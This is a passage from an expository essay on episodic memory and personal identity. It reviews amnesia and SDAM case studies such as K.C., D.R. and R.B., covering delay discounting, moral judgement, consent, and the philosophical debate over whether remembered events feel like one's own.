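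Brain injuries rarely damage only one kind of memory, so healthy people who have never been able to relive events are a useful comparison. *Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults* (Palombo et al., 2015) describes three such people, all middle-aged, with no brain injury or illness that could explain the problem. Palombo's colleague Brian Levine said that they learned normally and held professional careers, but that it was as if they had experienced their past "in the third person" (quoted in MinnPost, 2015).

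If remembered events mattered enough to make Anna fail Parfit's test, people with a complete form of this condition would fail it every night. Few philosophers would accept that these people are never the same person from one day to the next, even though they keep jobs, friends and bank accounts for decades.

However, the people studied so far may not have a complete form of it. In *Lifelong impairment in episodic re-experiencing*, Conti, Teghil and colleagues (2023) examined D.R., a 53-year-old woman with a master's degree, an active life and satisfying relationships. She said she could not relive any event, even with cues from people who had been there. The researchers asked her to describe one event from each of five periods of her life, then separated details of the event itself from other material, such as general facts. She gave a smaller share of details about the events, and many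 more facts, than seven women of similar age and education.

But D.R.'s descriptions fell significantly short of the other women's only for events from childhood and adolescence, not for those after the age of 18. She had taught herself to search for events by starting from a period of her life and moving from one personal fact to another, which may have helped her score. She could also have described an event in detail without reliving it, or remembered one that she described thinly. She did badly on a test of famous public events too, so her problem may not have been limited to memories of her own life.

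*Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, June 2026) describes a 60-year-old military veteran who had had trouble recalling events all his life. He went to a memory clinic because recent conflicts with people close to him had made him worry about dementia. He scored 95 out of 100 on a general test of thinking and memory and had no problems with everyday functioning. A brain scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet beneath his right eye socket, but he had no memory of how it got there. Most of what he knew about his past came from family and friends.

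*Cortical thickness and volume differences in individuals with Severely-Deficient Autobiographical Memory* (Peng and Levine, 2025) compared a larger group of people who have the condition to healthy people. The thickness and volume of the cortex were similar overall, but there were subtle signs that both were greater in regions linked to semantic memory in people with the condition. This would make sense if they rely on facts to do what others do with remembered events. The British Psychological Society notes that researchers don't yet know whether these people are at the low end of a normal range or belong to a separate group.

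These cases are weaker evidence than K.C.'s about life with no remembered events, since some event memory may remain. But they are better evidence about how much an ordinary life depends on reliving the past, because there is no brain injury that could have other effects. Ordinary life seems to depend on it less than most people would guess, though being without it does cause some difficulty. D.R., for example, found it frustrating when a friend was astonished that she didn't remember a trip they had taken together.

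### What "memories make us who we are" might mean

In more recent work, Schechtman gives remembered events a smaller but more specific role. She points out that people who say "memories make us who we are" may have different kinds of memory and identity in mind. They may also mean that past experiences make us who we are, and that memories are only how we know about those experiences.

Schechtman's own proposal concerns memories that people use to feel something now. She imagines a used-car salesman whose manager is shouting at him for missing his quota. Years ago he made the play that won his town its first championship. Remembering it reminds him that he is more than a bad salesman, and he is proud of it because he regards that young player as himself. If he learned that his part in the win had been trivial, he might be crushed. Schechtman calls this "strong identification". It has the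 same structure as looking forward to a holiday, which turns to disappointment if the holiday is cancelled.

Identifying with a past person doesn't make someone that person. If it did, the man who remembers Hastings would be William. Schechtman thinks shared social practice sets the limits of a person's identity. Banks, courts and passport offices keep track of human beings, and a man who bought bonds in 1990 owns them even if he doesn't remember buying them. But she also thinks people need a robust sense of themselves as continuing beings to live as persons among others. In her view, remembering and anticipating with strong identification are uniquely suited to producing that sense.

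This proposal fits Craver's form, with a sense of oneself as a continuing being filling the role of the capacity. A little evidence supports it. In an online study, *Past I-Self Continuity Contributes to Diachronic Unity* (Davis, Addis and Tippett, 2026) found that people who felt they were the same person over time also reported more continuity with their past selves as the ones having the experiences. But both measures were self-reports, and they may partly have captured the same feeling. Schechtman herself stresses in her talk *Remember Who You Are* that people and cultures vary widely in how they relate to the personal past.

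The salesman's pride may not depend on episodic memory either. Suppose he forgot the game entirely but kept the newspaper cutting. He could still read it after a bad day and feel proud, because he would know that he was the player in the photograph. K.C. was similarly delighted by his contribution to memory research, though he remembered none of the testing. But someone had to tell K.C. about it first, whereas a salesman who remembers his winning play can recall it whenever he likes.

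## Time, planning and responsibility without episodic memory

K.C. had as much trouble imagining his future as remembering his past. Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds, K.C. said he didn't know. Tulving asked what his mind was like when he tried to think about it, and he answered, "Blank, I guess." He compared it to looking for a chair in an empty room, and to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold him up.

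Researchers have tested several of the abilities needed to plan, wait for a reward and understand a promise. Patients with episodic amnesia do much better on these tests than K.C.'s inability to picture tomorrow would suggest.

### Imagining new scenes

Other people with amnesia have also found the future blank, as K.C. did. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, mention Henry Molaison (H.M.), who became amnesic after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. When asked about tomorrow in 1992, he answered, "whatever is beneficial".

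In 2007, Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether people with amnesia can imagine the future, comparing five men with hippocampal damage to ten healthy people (Scientific American, *Amnesiacs Not Only Forget the Past, They Cannot Imagine the Future*). *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* (Hurley and colleagues, 2011) reports that the patients could mention things that might be in an imagined scene but could not fit them together into one coherent space. They had this problem even with fictitious scenes that belonged to no particular time, so their difficulty may lie in building scenes rather than in thinking about time. A rival theory is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences, which these patients could not retrieve.

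Larry Squire and colleagues suspect that damage outside the hippocampus explains why some people with amnesia describe imagined future events in less detail. B.L., one of six patients tested in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015), had a cardiac arrest after an electric shock in 1985. The damage to his hippocampus was mostly limited to one part, the dentate gyrus, but he still gave fewer details about imagined future events than about 92 percent of healthy people would. His brain had also shrunk somewhat overall, so his case doesn't settle the dispute.

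Some patients can also imagine the future better than single-word tests suggest. Kwan first gave the patients single words, such as "lemon", and five minutes to describe a future event that each word brought to mind. About a year later, five of them, not including K.C., described future events that they or their families had suggested, such as an anniversary. Three of the five did noticeably better than before, and one of these, L.D., reached the average range.

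### Knowing about time without picturing it

D.B., the 79-year-old who could not recollect anything he had done, became amnesic when a cardiac arrest cut off the oxygen to his brain (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002, *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*). Stanley Klein, Judith Loftus and John Kihlstrom reported in 2002 that he could not project himself into his own past or future, but still knew about the past and likely future of the wider world. They concluded that thinking about one's own past and future depends on a different kind of memory from thinking about the world's.

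The contrast between personal and public time may not be that sharp. Race and colleagues (2012) found in *Losing sight of the future* that damage to the medial temporal lobes, the region that includes the hippocampus, also impaired patients' thinking about the public future. D.B.'s case shows that someone can lose much more of their grasp of personal time than of public time, but not that public time is always spared.

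K.C. also understood time well. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reports his answers to Shayna Rosenbaum's questions about it. He said that the future was "events that haven't happened yet" and that he could change it "by doing different things", but that nobody can change the past. He added that a future event won't always be in the future "because time moves on", and he knew what time travel would be.

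He could apply these ideas to his own life. Given 15 events that happened between 1960 and his accident in 1981, he put ten in the right order on a timeline. Four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about: three accidents that had knocked him out and the time he permed his hair. He placed events too close together and too close to the present, perhaps because he usually thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

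On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, K.C. scored in the lowest one percent for living for present pleasure. His highest scores were for feeling positive about his past and for being oriented toward the future. Craver and colleagues conclude that he was not "stuck in time", a phrase often used to describe people with amnesia. They accept that he could neither relive the past nor imagine future events in detail, but argue that a person's sense of time involves more than these abilities.

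Their argument does not refute Tulving's narrower claim. K.C.'s answers show that he believed he had continued to exist, but we can learn little from them about whether he felt that he had.

He also knew that regret meant wishing you hadn't done something, and that a person who felt it might "try to make it right". But he could not think of anything he regretted himself, or name a regret that Richard Nixon might have had.

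Some choices between gambles may show whether people anticipate regret without asking them about it. Many people would take a certain $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. This is inconsistent by the standard theory of rational choice, because the second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. One explanation is that people imagine the regret they would feel if they gave up a sure thing and lost. Craver, Cova and colleagues used this kind of choice in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel* to test whether the effect depends on being able to imagine one's future. K.C. was as prone to the inconsistency as healthy people were. He may have taken regret into account without picturing it, or the effect may have nothing to do with regret.

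### Choosing between money now and money later

K.C. might have talked sensibly about the future without caring about it, just as a person born blind can use visual metaphors correctly. Kwan and her colleagues tested this with choices about money. Most people value $100 today more than $100 next year. This drop in value is called delay discounting, and researchers measure it by offering people a choice between a small sum now and a larger one later.

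Kwan offered $100 or $2,000 after seven delays, from one week to ten years. At each delay, a computer adjusted the immediate sum over six choices until it was close to the sum that the person found just as attractive as the delayed one. A graph of these sums against the delays is a discounting curve. *Decision Making and Impulsivity in Young Adult Cannabis Users* gives a common formula for its shape:

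V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the delayed amount, D is the delay, V is the immediate amount that the person finds equally attractive, and k is the person's discounting rate. Suppose Maria's k is 0.05 per month and someone offers her $2,000 in a year. Then V = 2,000/(1 + 0.05 × 12) = 2,000/1.6 = $1,250, so she would accept any immediate sum above $1,250 instead. If she had to wait ten years, V would fall to about $286. Her brother is more impatient, with a k of 0.5 per month, so he values the $2,000 at about $286 when the wait is one year.

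K.C.'s discounting curve was almost the same as that of healthy people. It should have dropped far more steeply if only the present mattered to him, and it should have been flat if time meant nothing to him, because he would always have chosen the larger sum.

Kwan compared curves by the area beneath them, which doesn't require the formula to be right. The table shows how many standard deviations each patient was from the healthy average. About two-thirds of healthy people score between −1 and 1. For the money choices, a higher score means more willingness to wait.

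| Patient | Cause of amnesia | Detail in imagined future | Waiting for $100 | Waiting for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | Head injury | −2.68 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| D.A. | Brain infection | −1.65 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| D.G. | Cardiac arrest | −2.46 | −0.31 | −0.55 |
| L.D. | Epilepsy surgery | −0.89 | −0.57 | 0.69 |
| B.L. | Electric shock and cardiac arrest | −1.43 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| S.N. | Stroke | −2.07 | −0.66 | −0.35 |

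All six made choices within the normal range of 20 healthy people. The test can detect the effects of some brain damage. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2021) found that 12 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, discounted delayed money more steeply than 41 healthy people.

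Six people with amnesia are too few to rule out a modest effect, though. If amnesia made a man of average patience one standard deviation less patient, he would still be more patient than about 16 percent of healthy people, and Kwan would have classed him as normal. The group's average scores, −0.11 for $100 and 0.04 for $2,000, give no sign that all six had become less patient, but with so few people the true average could easily be half a standard deviation lower. The money was also hypothetical, although several studies have found that people discount real money at similar rates.

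The patients' explanations suggest that they didn't need to picture the future to value it. D.A. said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, which he knew about from his former profession. K.C. supposed that he would put the money in the bank. Most of the others relied on a "gut feeling".

Healthy people usually become more willing to wait for money when reminded of an event they expect around the time it would arrive. Kwan repeated the test with such reminders, such as a granddaughter's birthday party. D.G. and B.L. became clearly more patient, even though D.G. was one of the worst at imagining the future. The effect was smallest in K.C., at about the fifth percentile of healthy people.

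Daniela Palombo's group, by contrast, found in 2015 that such reminders didn't help their amnesic patients, although those patients' ordinary discounting was normal too. They asked people to imagine spending a particular sum in a standard setting, such as $42 at a theatre in two months. Kwan suggests that her patients could use what they knew about their own plans, whereas Palombo's had to imagine the theatre scene in detail. That is plausible, but the effect also varies widely among healthy people, and reminders made a few of them less patient, so two small groups could differ partly by chance.

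### Growing up with amnesia

K.C. and D.B. had normal memory for decades before they became amnesic. They could have learned what time is by remembering some events and looking forward to others, then kept that knowledge after losing the ability to do either. People with developmental amnesia, whose hippocampus was damaged early in life, provide a better test of whether anyone can acquire that knowledge without normal episodic memory.

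H.C., who never developed normal episodic memory, chose between immediate and delayed money much as healthy people do. She also scored low on living for present pleasure and on fatalism, the belief that nothing she does will change her future. So a person can learn to value the future without ever having had normal episodic memory. These results don't show whether she would have understood all the questions about time that K.C. was asked, but it would be surprising if someone who made these choices consistently had no concept of time.

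She did badly at imagining the future when researchers gave her single words, but well when they described a situation in a full sentence, such as walking along a busy fishing harbour. Jon, another patient with developmental amnesia, had lost half the volume of both hippocampi. He could also imagine fictitious and future scenes, unlike most patients who became amnesic as adults.

Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, point out that what was left of Jon's hippocampi was still active in brain scans. The same was true of P01, who became amnesic as an adult and could also imagine such scenes. The surviving tissue might be enough for imagining a scene but not for remembering an event. Children's brains may also develop other ways of imagining scenes. Jon and H.C. kept some episodic abilities, so they are weak evidence about life without any.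 They are better evidence that a person with a poor memory for events can still imagine the future.

### Moral dilemmas

Being responsible also involves judging what is right. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in standard moral dilemmas, patients with damage limited to both hippocampi approved of harming one person to save several significantly less often than healthy people did. The patients also had higher skin conductance during the task, a sign of stronger emotion.

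K.C.'s strong preference for saving the many was the opposite of this, and his frontal injuries are one possible reason. A later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018), reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage were also unusually willing to harm one person to save several. That area overlaps with K.C.'s orbitofrontal injury. But such patients also discount delayed rewards steeply, and K.C. didn't, so the explanation fits him only in part.

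None of this shows that amnesia makes people morally incompetent. Philosophers disagree about whether to harm one person to save five, and K.C. and the patients who refused both gave answers that many thoughtful people would defend. An unusual answer to an extreme dilemma is also weak evidence of how someone will handle everyday obligations, such as returning something they borrowed.

### Promises, blame and consent

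Suppose K.C. had promised on Monday to help a neighbour on Thursday. He knew that Thursday would come and that what he did now could affect it, and he could give up something now for something later. That seems enough to make a sincere promise, even if he couldn't picture himself helping. By Tuesday he would have forgotten the promise, but a note on the calendar could have reminded him, as it does other forgetful people, and K.C. already relied on notes. It would be unfair to blame him for missing the appointment if nobody had helped him write it down.

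Blame for something done before the injury is harder to judge. Tom, the man who insulted his neighbour and then lost his memory in a car accident, can learn from her what he said. If he is like K.C., he can understand that he can't unsay it, and that people who regret something try to make it right. He can probably also imagine how things might have gone differently. *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) found that patients with hippocampal damage did about as well as healthy people on two tests of reasoning about what might have been.

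So his neighbour can reasonably ask him for an apology, but she can't expect him to explain why he said it, because he doesn't remember what he was thinking. He may also be unable to feel the kind of remorse that comes from recalling her face at the time. Blaming him is pointless if she wants that kind of remorse, but it may still do some good if she wants him to acknowledge the wrong and treat her better.

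All six of Kwan's patients gave written consent to her experiments, but when five of them came back about a year later, they didn't remember having taken part. A patient who can follow an explanation and weigh the risks may be able to consent to an hour of tests. However, he can't withdraw a week later from a study he has forgotten joining. During a long study, researchers should explain it again at each visit and ask whether the patient still wants to take part. A patient deciding about surgery may need more help. He may know that he would be in a wheelchair for six months but be unable to imagine getting to his own bathroom in one. His doctor can describe this to him or take him home to try it.

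## Remembering events without feeling they are one's own

K.C. knew many facts about his life but could not recall a single scene from it. An engineer known as R.B. could recall scenes from his childhood and student days in detail, but for months he did not feel that they had happened to him. If his case is what it seems, a person can remember an event without feeling that it is part of their own past.

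### The memories R.B. did not own

In 2002 a car hit R.B., who was 43, while he was riding his bicycle. He broke his pelvis and several ribs and injured his head. Klein and Nichols report that he had trouble paying attention, mild difficulty with language, and a gap in his memory of several days on either side of the accident. Otherwise his memory of his earlier life seemed fine. He could say where he had lived, who his friends were and where he had gone to school.

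About two months after leaving the hospital, when he was off painkillers, he said that he did not "own" any memory from before the accident. He could clearly recall being at the beach in New London with his family as a child, but it was like looking at "a photo of someone else's vacation". He could picture himself studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, but it was like imagining something his parents had told him about their own college days. He did own the fact that he had a degree from MIT, and thought this might just be because he accepted it as true.

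Klein and Nichols had several reasons to think R.B. was remembering events and not reciting facts. He said he was recalling scenes, he knew when and where they had taken place, and he could bring them to mind at will. When someone could check a memory, they confirmed that the event had happened. R.B. also had no doubt about who he was, and his memories of events since the accident felt fully his own.

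He regained his sense of owning the older memories piecemeal. Every so often he would think of something from his past and suddenly feel that the memory was his, while a closely related one still felt foreign. He could find no pattern in the order. After about eight months he seemed to own them all.

In the meantime he had to learn to walk again. This did not make him unhappy, because he felt as if he were learning for the first time. He knew he had once been able to walk, but "it wasn't 'me' who once could walk". R.B.'s reaction suggests that knowing what one used to do isn't always enough to produce a sense of loss, or the pride that Schechtman's salesman took in his winning play. However, brain injury can leave people untroubled for other reasons.

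R.B. could still plan for the future while his past did not feel like his own, so planning apparently does not require that feeling of ownership. He found complex plans hard when he went back to work, but he attributed this to his poor working memory and compensated by writing lists.

### A model with two parts

Klein and Nichols propose that two processes normally work together when someone remembers an event. One supplies the content, such as the beach and the family, and the other marks that content as "mine". They think the first process still worked in R.B., but the second had failed for events before the accident.

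The idea grew out of an earlier theory. In *A Theory of Autobiographical Memory*, Klein, German and colleagues (2004) compare a memory to a file with three slots: a person, that person's attitude, and an event. "I remember singing in the park" has "self" in the first slot, "remember" in the second and the singing in the third. They asked what would happen if the brain got the person slot wrong. If it put somebody else there, a woman would seem to be remembering another person's experiences, as if by telepathy. If it put "self" there by mistake, she might read *The Lord of the Rings* and later "remember" visiting the Shire with Frodo. If it left the slot empty, she would recall events from her own life as plain facts about the world.

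The empty slot explanation only partly fits R.B.'s case. He compared knowing about his past to knowing about the Civil War, but he also insisted that he was remembering scenes, not facts. If the fault lay in filling the slot, it should have affected his new memories too, but it didn't. Klein and Nichols admit they cannot explain why.

They suspect that what was missing was a special way of representing oneself as "I". Adapting an example from the philosopher John Perry, they imagine a man called Hector, who learns that a bear is about to attack Hector. He won't run unless he also realizes that he is Hector. The comparison is not exact, because Hector doesn't know that he is Hector, whereas R.B. knew that he was the boy on the beach but didn't feel that he was.

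Their model conflicts with the philosopher Thomas Reid's claim, made in 1785, that nobody can remember something without being convinced that he existed at the time, and that to suppose otherwise is a contradiction. A weaker version of the claim is that human brains just happen to work this way. The memory system might be unable to produce a scene from the past without the feeling of having been there, just as people who look at the inside of a mask see a face that bulges outwards (the hollow-face illusion).

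R.B. seems to be a counterexample to both versions, though he did believe that the scenes came from his own life. He said that "intellectually" he never doubted it, perhaps because his memories fitted together and led up to the present. Reid claimed that we know this "immediately, and not by reasoning", but R.B. needed reasoning to be convinced of it.

Klein and Nichols also use the case to defend the idea of quasi-memory against Schechtman, who argued that a memory's "mineness" is inseparable from its content. They leave open whether R.B.'s recollections count as quasi-memories, because a memory without the usual sense of "I" may not have the right kind of cause. They suggest that learning how the brain produces the feeling of ownership could help us judge whether that feeling is good evidence that the same self has persisted. R.B.'s case alone doesn't make it bad evidence, because a feeling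 that is sometimes missing when the self has persisted can still be reliable when it is present.

### Did the scenes feel like memories at all?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, argues that Klein and Nichols misdescribed R.B. by treating his memories as normal except for one missing feature. She thinks his words suggest that they didn't feel like memories at all. He said the scene in the lounge had "the feeling of imagining", and he referred to the Civil War, which nobody alive remembers. Even his remark that the beach scene "was not my memory" is ambiguous. It could mean that the scene felt like somebody else's memory, if the stress is on "my", or like something other than a memory, if the stress is on "memory".

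Roache sees a difficulty with R.B.'s comparison to imagining, because imagined scenes can feel exactly like memories. Oliver Sacks vividly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house during the Second World War, but one of his brothers told him that they had both been away at the time. Sacks had built the scene from another brother's letter. Roache suggests that R.B.'s scenes may have felt like something he had just imagined. People usually know when they have just made something up, but this awareness fades with time. She also mentions George Harrison, who wrote "My Sweet Lord" without realizing that he was copying "He's So Fine". R.B.'s childhood memories may have seemed new to him, much as the old song seemed new to Harrison.

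R.B. may have felt that his memories were not his own because they had some added abnormal feature, rather than because they lacked something. Similarly, people with schizophrenia often say that their actions are not their own, and according to the most influential theory, their experience of acting has something extra that healthy people's does not.

Roache then considers whether Klein and Nichols could concede that R.B.'s scenes lacked ownership only because they didn't feel like memories, but still hold that ownership is an optional part of remembering. She has no objection if this means that any one memory could fail to feel like a memory, since nobody expects memory to be perfect. But she thinks Klein and Nichols need the stronger claim that a person's memories might never feel like memories. She argues that this is impossible, because episodic memory is a way of knowing about the past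 without having to work it out.

Suppose Ruth can call up accurate scenes from her past, but they never feel different from scenes she has made up. She pictures herself putting her keys on the piano. She can't tell whether she is remembering or guessing, so she has to go and look. She can't learn anything even from her accurate scenes without checking them. On Roache's view, Ruth doesn't have episodic memory.

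Klein (2016) replied in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* with new quotations from more than 20 pages of interview transcripts. R.B. said that recalling his life before the accident was like watching a movie "about me that I didn't make", but he felt that he had "lived through" what happened afterwards. Working out that a memory must be about him did not help him feel that it was his. Klein adds that R.B. could tell the memories he owned from those he didn't, and that other people had confirmed many of the events. Klein argues that if R.B. had imagined the scenes, an unprecedented number of imaginings would have had to turn into memories within months.

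Part of this reply doesn't answer Roache, who accepts that R.B. was remembering real events and claims only that it felt to him like imagining. The comparison with a movie is also inconclusive, because watching a movie doesn't feel like remembering. R.B.'s recovery is better evidence for Klein. When the scene in the MIT lounge came to feel like his own, the only change R.B. mentioned was that it was now clearly part of his life, as one would expect if the content had always been there and only the mark was missing. But Roache could answer that the scene had begun to feel like a memory again, and that the sense of ownership came with that feeling.

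By 2016 Klein held that a scene from the past counts as a recollection only if it comes with the feeling that it is one's own, much as Tulving made autonoetic awareness part of episodic memory. Without that feeling, Klein thought, the experience is merely "memory-like". He and Roache therefore agree that R.B.'s scenes didn't feel like full memories, but disagree about why. Klein attributes this to the missing feeling of ownership, whereas Roache thinks that feeling was missing because the scenes didn't feel like memories. Klein's later position is hard to reconcile with his and Nichols's original claim that R.B. had episodic memories that lacked only ownership.

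Roache's argument about knowledge is persuasive, but Ruth's problem is that she can't tell remembering from imagining, not that she can't tell whose past she is remembering. A person could conceivably experience scenes that felt like records of real events but not of her own life, and still learn from them that somebody had left the keys on the piano. Roache therefore needs her reading of what R.B. said to show that ownership is essential to memory, and his words fit either reading.

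Whoever is right, accurate scenes from R.B.'s past came to mind for months without the feeling that he had lived through them. A follower of Reid could deny that these were memories, but would then need another name for R.B.'s recall of the beach.

Further testing might have settled the dispute. For example, researchers could have asked R.B. to imagine invented scenes and say whether they felt different from the scenes that didn't feel like his own. But Trakas (2021) points out in *The sense of mineness in personal memory* that the evidence comes from interviews and that R.B. does not seem to have had thorough formal testing. She also found that an important quotation differs between publications. In the 2012 version, R.B. says he can relive the scene in the lounge, while in a 2015 version he says only that it is like imagining it. R.B. also gave some of his descriptions after his memories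 had started to feel like his again, so he was describing the earlier experience from memory.

### What the feeling of ownership might be

For Klein and Nichols, owning a memory means feeling that one is the same person who had the experience. The philosopher Jordi Fernández rejects this in *The experience of ownership in memory*, a Brains Blog summary of part of his 2019 book. He notes that R.B. described the beach as a scene "of me" and spoke of a sense of being there in the lounge, so R.B. seems to have felt that he was the person in the scene. Fernández proposes that R.B. lacked the feeling that the scene matched something in the past. He argues that people don't get the feeling that something really happened when they look at a photograph of it or picture it from a story they have heard. In *The ownership of memories* (2023), Fernández again argues against explaining ownership as a feeling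 of being the same person who witnessed the event.

The photograph seems a poor example for Fernández's purpose. Someone who looks at a stranger's holiday pictures rarely doubts that the holiday took place. She just knows it wasn't hers, and R.B. did say "someone else's vacation". Trakas objects that Fernández also leaves out remarks that count against his view, such as R.B.'s statement that it wasn't "me" who once could walk.

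Her main objection is that a memory can feel like one's own even when one knows it is false. Until she was about 20, she vividly remembered having dinner with her parents and the tango composer Enrique Discépolo, who had died decades before she was born. In a survey of more than 1,500 students, over a fifth reported having a memory of an event they no longer believed had happened.

Fernández could reply that a feeling can outlast a belief. People who know that two lines are the same length may still see one as longer, and Trakas might have known that the dinner never took place but still felt that it had. She says she had neither the belief nor the feeling. But the two are hard to tell apart in an experience that has since faded, so her example weakens Fernández's account without refuting it.

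Trakas thinks a better explanation may be that memories feel like ours because they seem to come from a past self who is the same as us. This is close to what Klein and Nichols first proposed, and it fits R.B.'s remarks about walking better than Fernández's account does. The two accounts also differ on what R.B. lost. On Fernández's account, his past had stopped feeling real, but he may still have felt that he was the person in it. If Trakas is right, R.B. had lost part of his felt continuity, even though he knew the facts of his life and never doubted who he was.

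### Other patients who felt detached from their past

In 1993, a car also hit M.L. while he was cycling. He was unconscious for six days, and afterwards he could not recall any event from before the accident. Levine, Black and colleagues (1998) reported in *Episodic memory and the self in a case of isolated retrograde amnesia* that his ability to learn new information was relatively well preserved. He relearned the facts of his earlier life but felt detached from them and, to a lesser degree, from what had happened since.

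Levine, Svoboda and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral and functional neuroanatomical correlates of anterograde autobiographical memory*, tested M.L.'s memory for everyday events. He and a group of healthy people recorded audio descriptions of events soon after they happened. Months later they listened to some of the recordings and said whether each one made them re-experience the event or whether they merely knew what had happened. They answered separately for images, emotions and the details of the event. The healthy people reported re-experiencing 75 to 85 percent of their memories, while M.L. reported re-experiencing only 25 to 41 percent of his. He rated his events at least as important as they rated theirs, so duller events do not explain the difference.

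M.L. also gave fewer details specific to the event, but he was compared with only five people and the difference was not statistically significant. Levine and colleagues suggest that someone can produce such details without re-experiencing the event. If so, M.L.'s newer memories somewhat resembled R.B.'s older ones. Sometimes, however, M.L. could not recall the scene at all. In one recording, he described going to the farmers' market with his children and buying worms for a fishing trip. When he heard the recording again, he wondered whether this was the day before his daughter caught the first fish, then gave up and said, "there is nothing." His detachment may have come largely from weak memories, whereas R.B.'s memories were vivid.

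M.L.'s injury seems to have affected a band of fibres that connects the frontal and temporal lobes on the right side of the brain. While he listened to his recordings of events, some regions near the midline of his brain were less active than in healthy people. This doesn't show which regions produce the feeling of ownership, because he also had widespread damage to nerve fibres, and his brain responded abnormally even to recordings about facts and routines, such as where his laundry room was. Klein and Nichols do not say which part of R.B.'s brain the accident damaged, so nobody can tell whether the two men had similar injuries.

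Two older cases resemble R.B.'s less than they first appear to. In 1964, George Talland described a patient who, according to Klein, could report his memories accurately but could not experience them as his own. But according to Trakas, the patient told an interviewer about events from his past and later believed that the interviewer had told him about them. That is a failure to remember where information came from, which can happen without loss of ownership. Klein and Nichols themselves thought the report too brief to support strong conclusions.

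In 1988, Donald Stuss and Antonio Guzman described J.V., who had lost most of the memories of his own life and relearned some of what had happened from photographs and conversations. He knew that these events had happened to him, but they had no personal warmth and seemed like stories other people had told him. He did know them secondhand, as most adults know about their first birthday, and we don't describe those adults as having a memory that they no longer feel is theirs.

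In 2021 Trakas called R.B. the only reported case of his kind. People with depersonalization, a condition in which they feel detached from their own thoughts, feelings or body, might provide more cases. Klein cites a 2005 questionnaire study for the claim that memories can feel like alien intrusions during the acute phase of depersonalization. Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire whether those memories are accurate or how they differ from imagined scenes, but they could test many people while the feeling lasts, which nobody can now do with R.B. He might have had depersonalization himself, since a frightening accident can bring it on. However, depersonalization usually makes the present feel unreal too, and R.B. felt that his life since the accident was his own.

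## Knowing what one is like: facts and traits in semantic memory

R.B.'s childhood felt like somebody else's, but he never doubted who he was. People know much about themselves without recalling scenes from the past. A woman asked whether she is stubborn can usually answer without thinking of a particular quarrel. Some patients who remember nothing they have done can answer just as reliably.

### Looking up a trait or working it out

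Psychologists have proposed two explanations of how people judge their own traits. On the computational view, a woman asked how stubborn she is searches her memory for times when she refused to back down and works out the answer from them. On the abstraction view, her mind has already condensed many such occasions into a summary, "usually stubborn", and she only has to look it up. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2004), in *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits*, favour the abstraction view and treat the summaries as a form of semantic memory.

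Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus compared the two views by timing healthy people. Some participants judged whether a trait such as "kind" described them, while others did a control task. Everyone then recalled an occasion when they had shown the trait. If judging the trait had already brought such occasions to mind, the first group should have been faster, but it wasn't.

Klein and colleagues conclude that people look for a summary first and search for events only if they don't find one. A summary saves them five or six seconds on average. Finding one also brings to mind events that contradict it. After recalling that he is usually friendly, a man is quicker to remember the day he snubbed a neighbour. This is useful because the exceptions show when the summary doesn't apply, while the memory of another friendly chat would add nothing to it.

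These experiments can't show that a summary is enough, though. Healthy people, unlike those with amnesia, can also remember the events behind the summary, and they might consult those memories in a way that the timings didn't detect.

### Rating oneself with and without memories

In most of these studies, the patient reads a list of 60 or 80 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "ungrateful", and circles "not at all", "somewhat", "quite a bit" or "definitely" for each. He repeats the ratings a week or more later, which shows whether his answers are stable. Someone who knows him well also rates him.

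Researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a father scores himself 4 for kind, 3 for stubborn, 3 for shy and 2 for messy, and his daughter gives him 3, 2, 2 and 1. The correlation is 1, even though she scored him one point lower on every trait. A high correlation therefore shows that two people agree about which traits fit best, but they may still disagree about how well those traits fit.

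| Patient | Own ratings, two occasions | Own ratings and those of someone close | Healthy people, two occasions | Healthy people and someone close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W.J., temporary amnesia | .74 | .65 (boyfriend) | .78 | .65 |
| D.B., lasting amnesia | .69 | .64 (daughter) | .74 | .62 |
| R.J., autism and poor memory for events | .86 | .56 (mother) | .78 | .50 |
| K.R., Alzheimer's disease | .86 | .31 (daughter) | not reported | .72 and .53 (two residents, rated by K.R.'s caregiver) |

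In this research, a patient's self-knowledge counts as "accurate" if he and a relative agree about what he is like roughly as well as healthy people and their relatives do. Even healthy people don't agree perfectly with their families. The relative may also be wrong, or may have told the patient what he is like.

*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., an 18-year-old student who suffered a concussion in a fall at the start of her second term at college. Five days later, the researchers read her 24 words, such as "river", and asked her to recall an event from the previous six months for each one. She recalled none, while three healthy students recalled events for 96 percent of the words. But she knew which classes she had taken and the names of her teachers. During the amnesia, and again four weeks later when her memories had returned, she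 rated what she had been like at college. Her ratings were about as stable as those of students who had never lost their memories.

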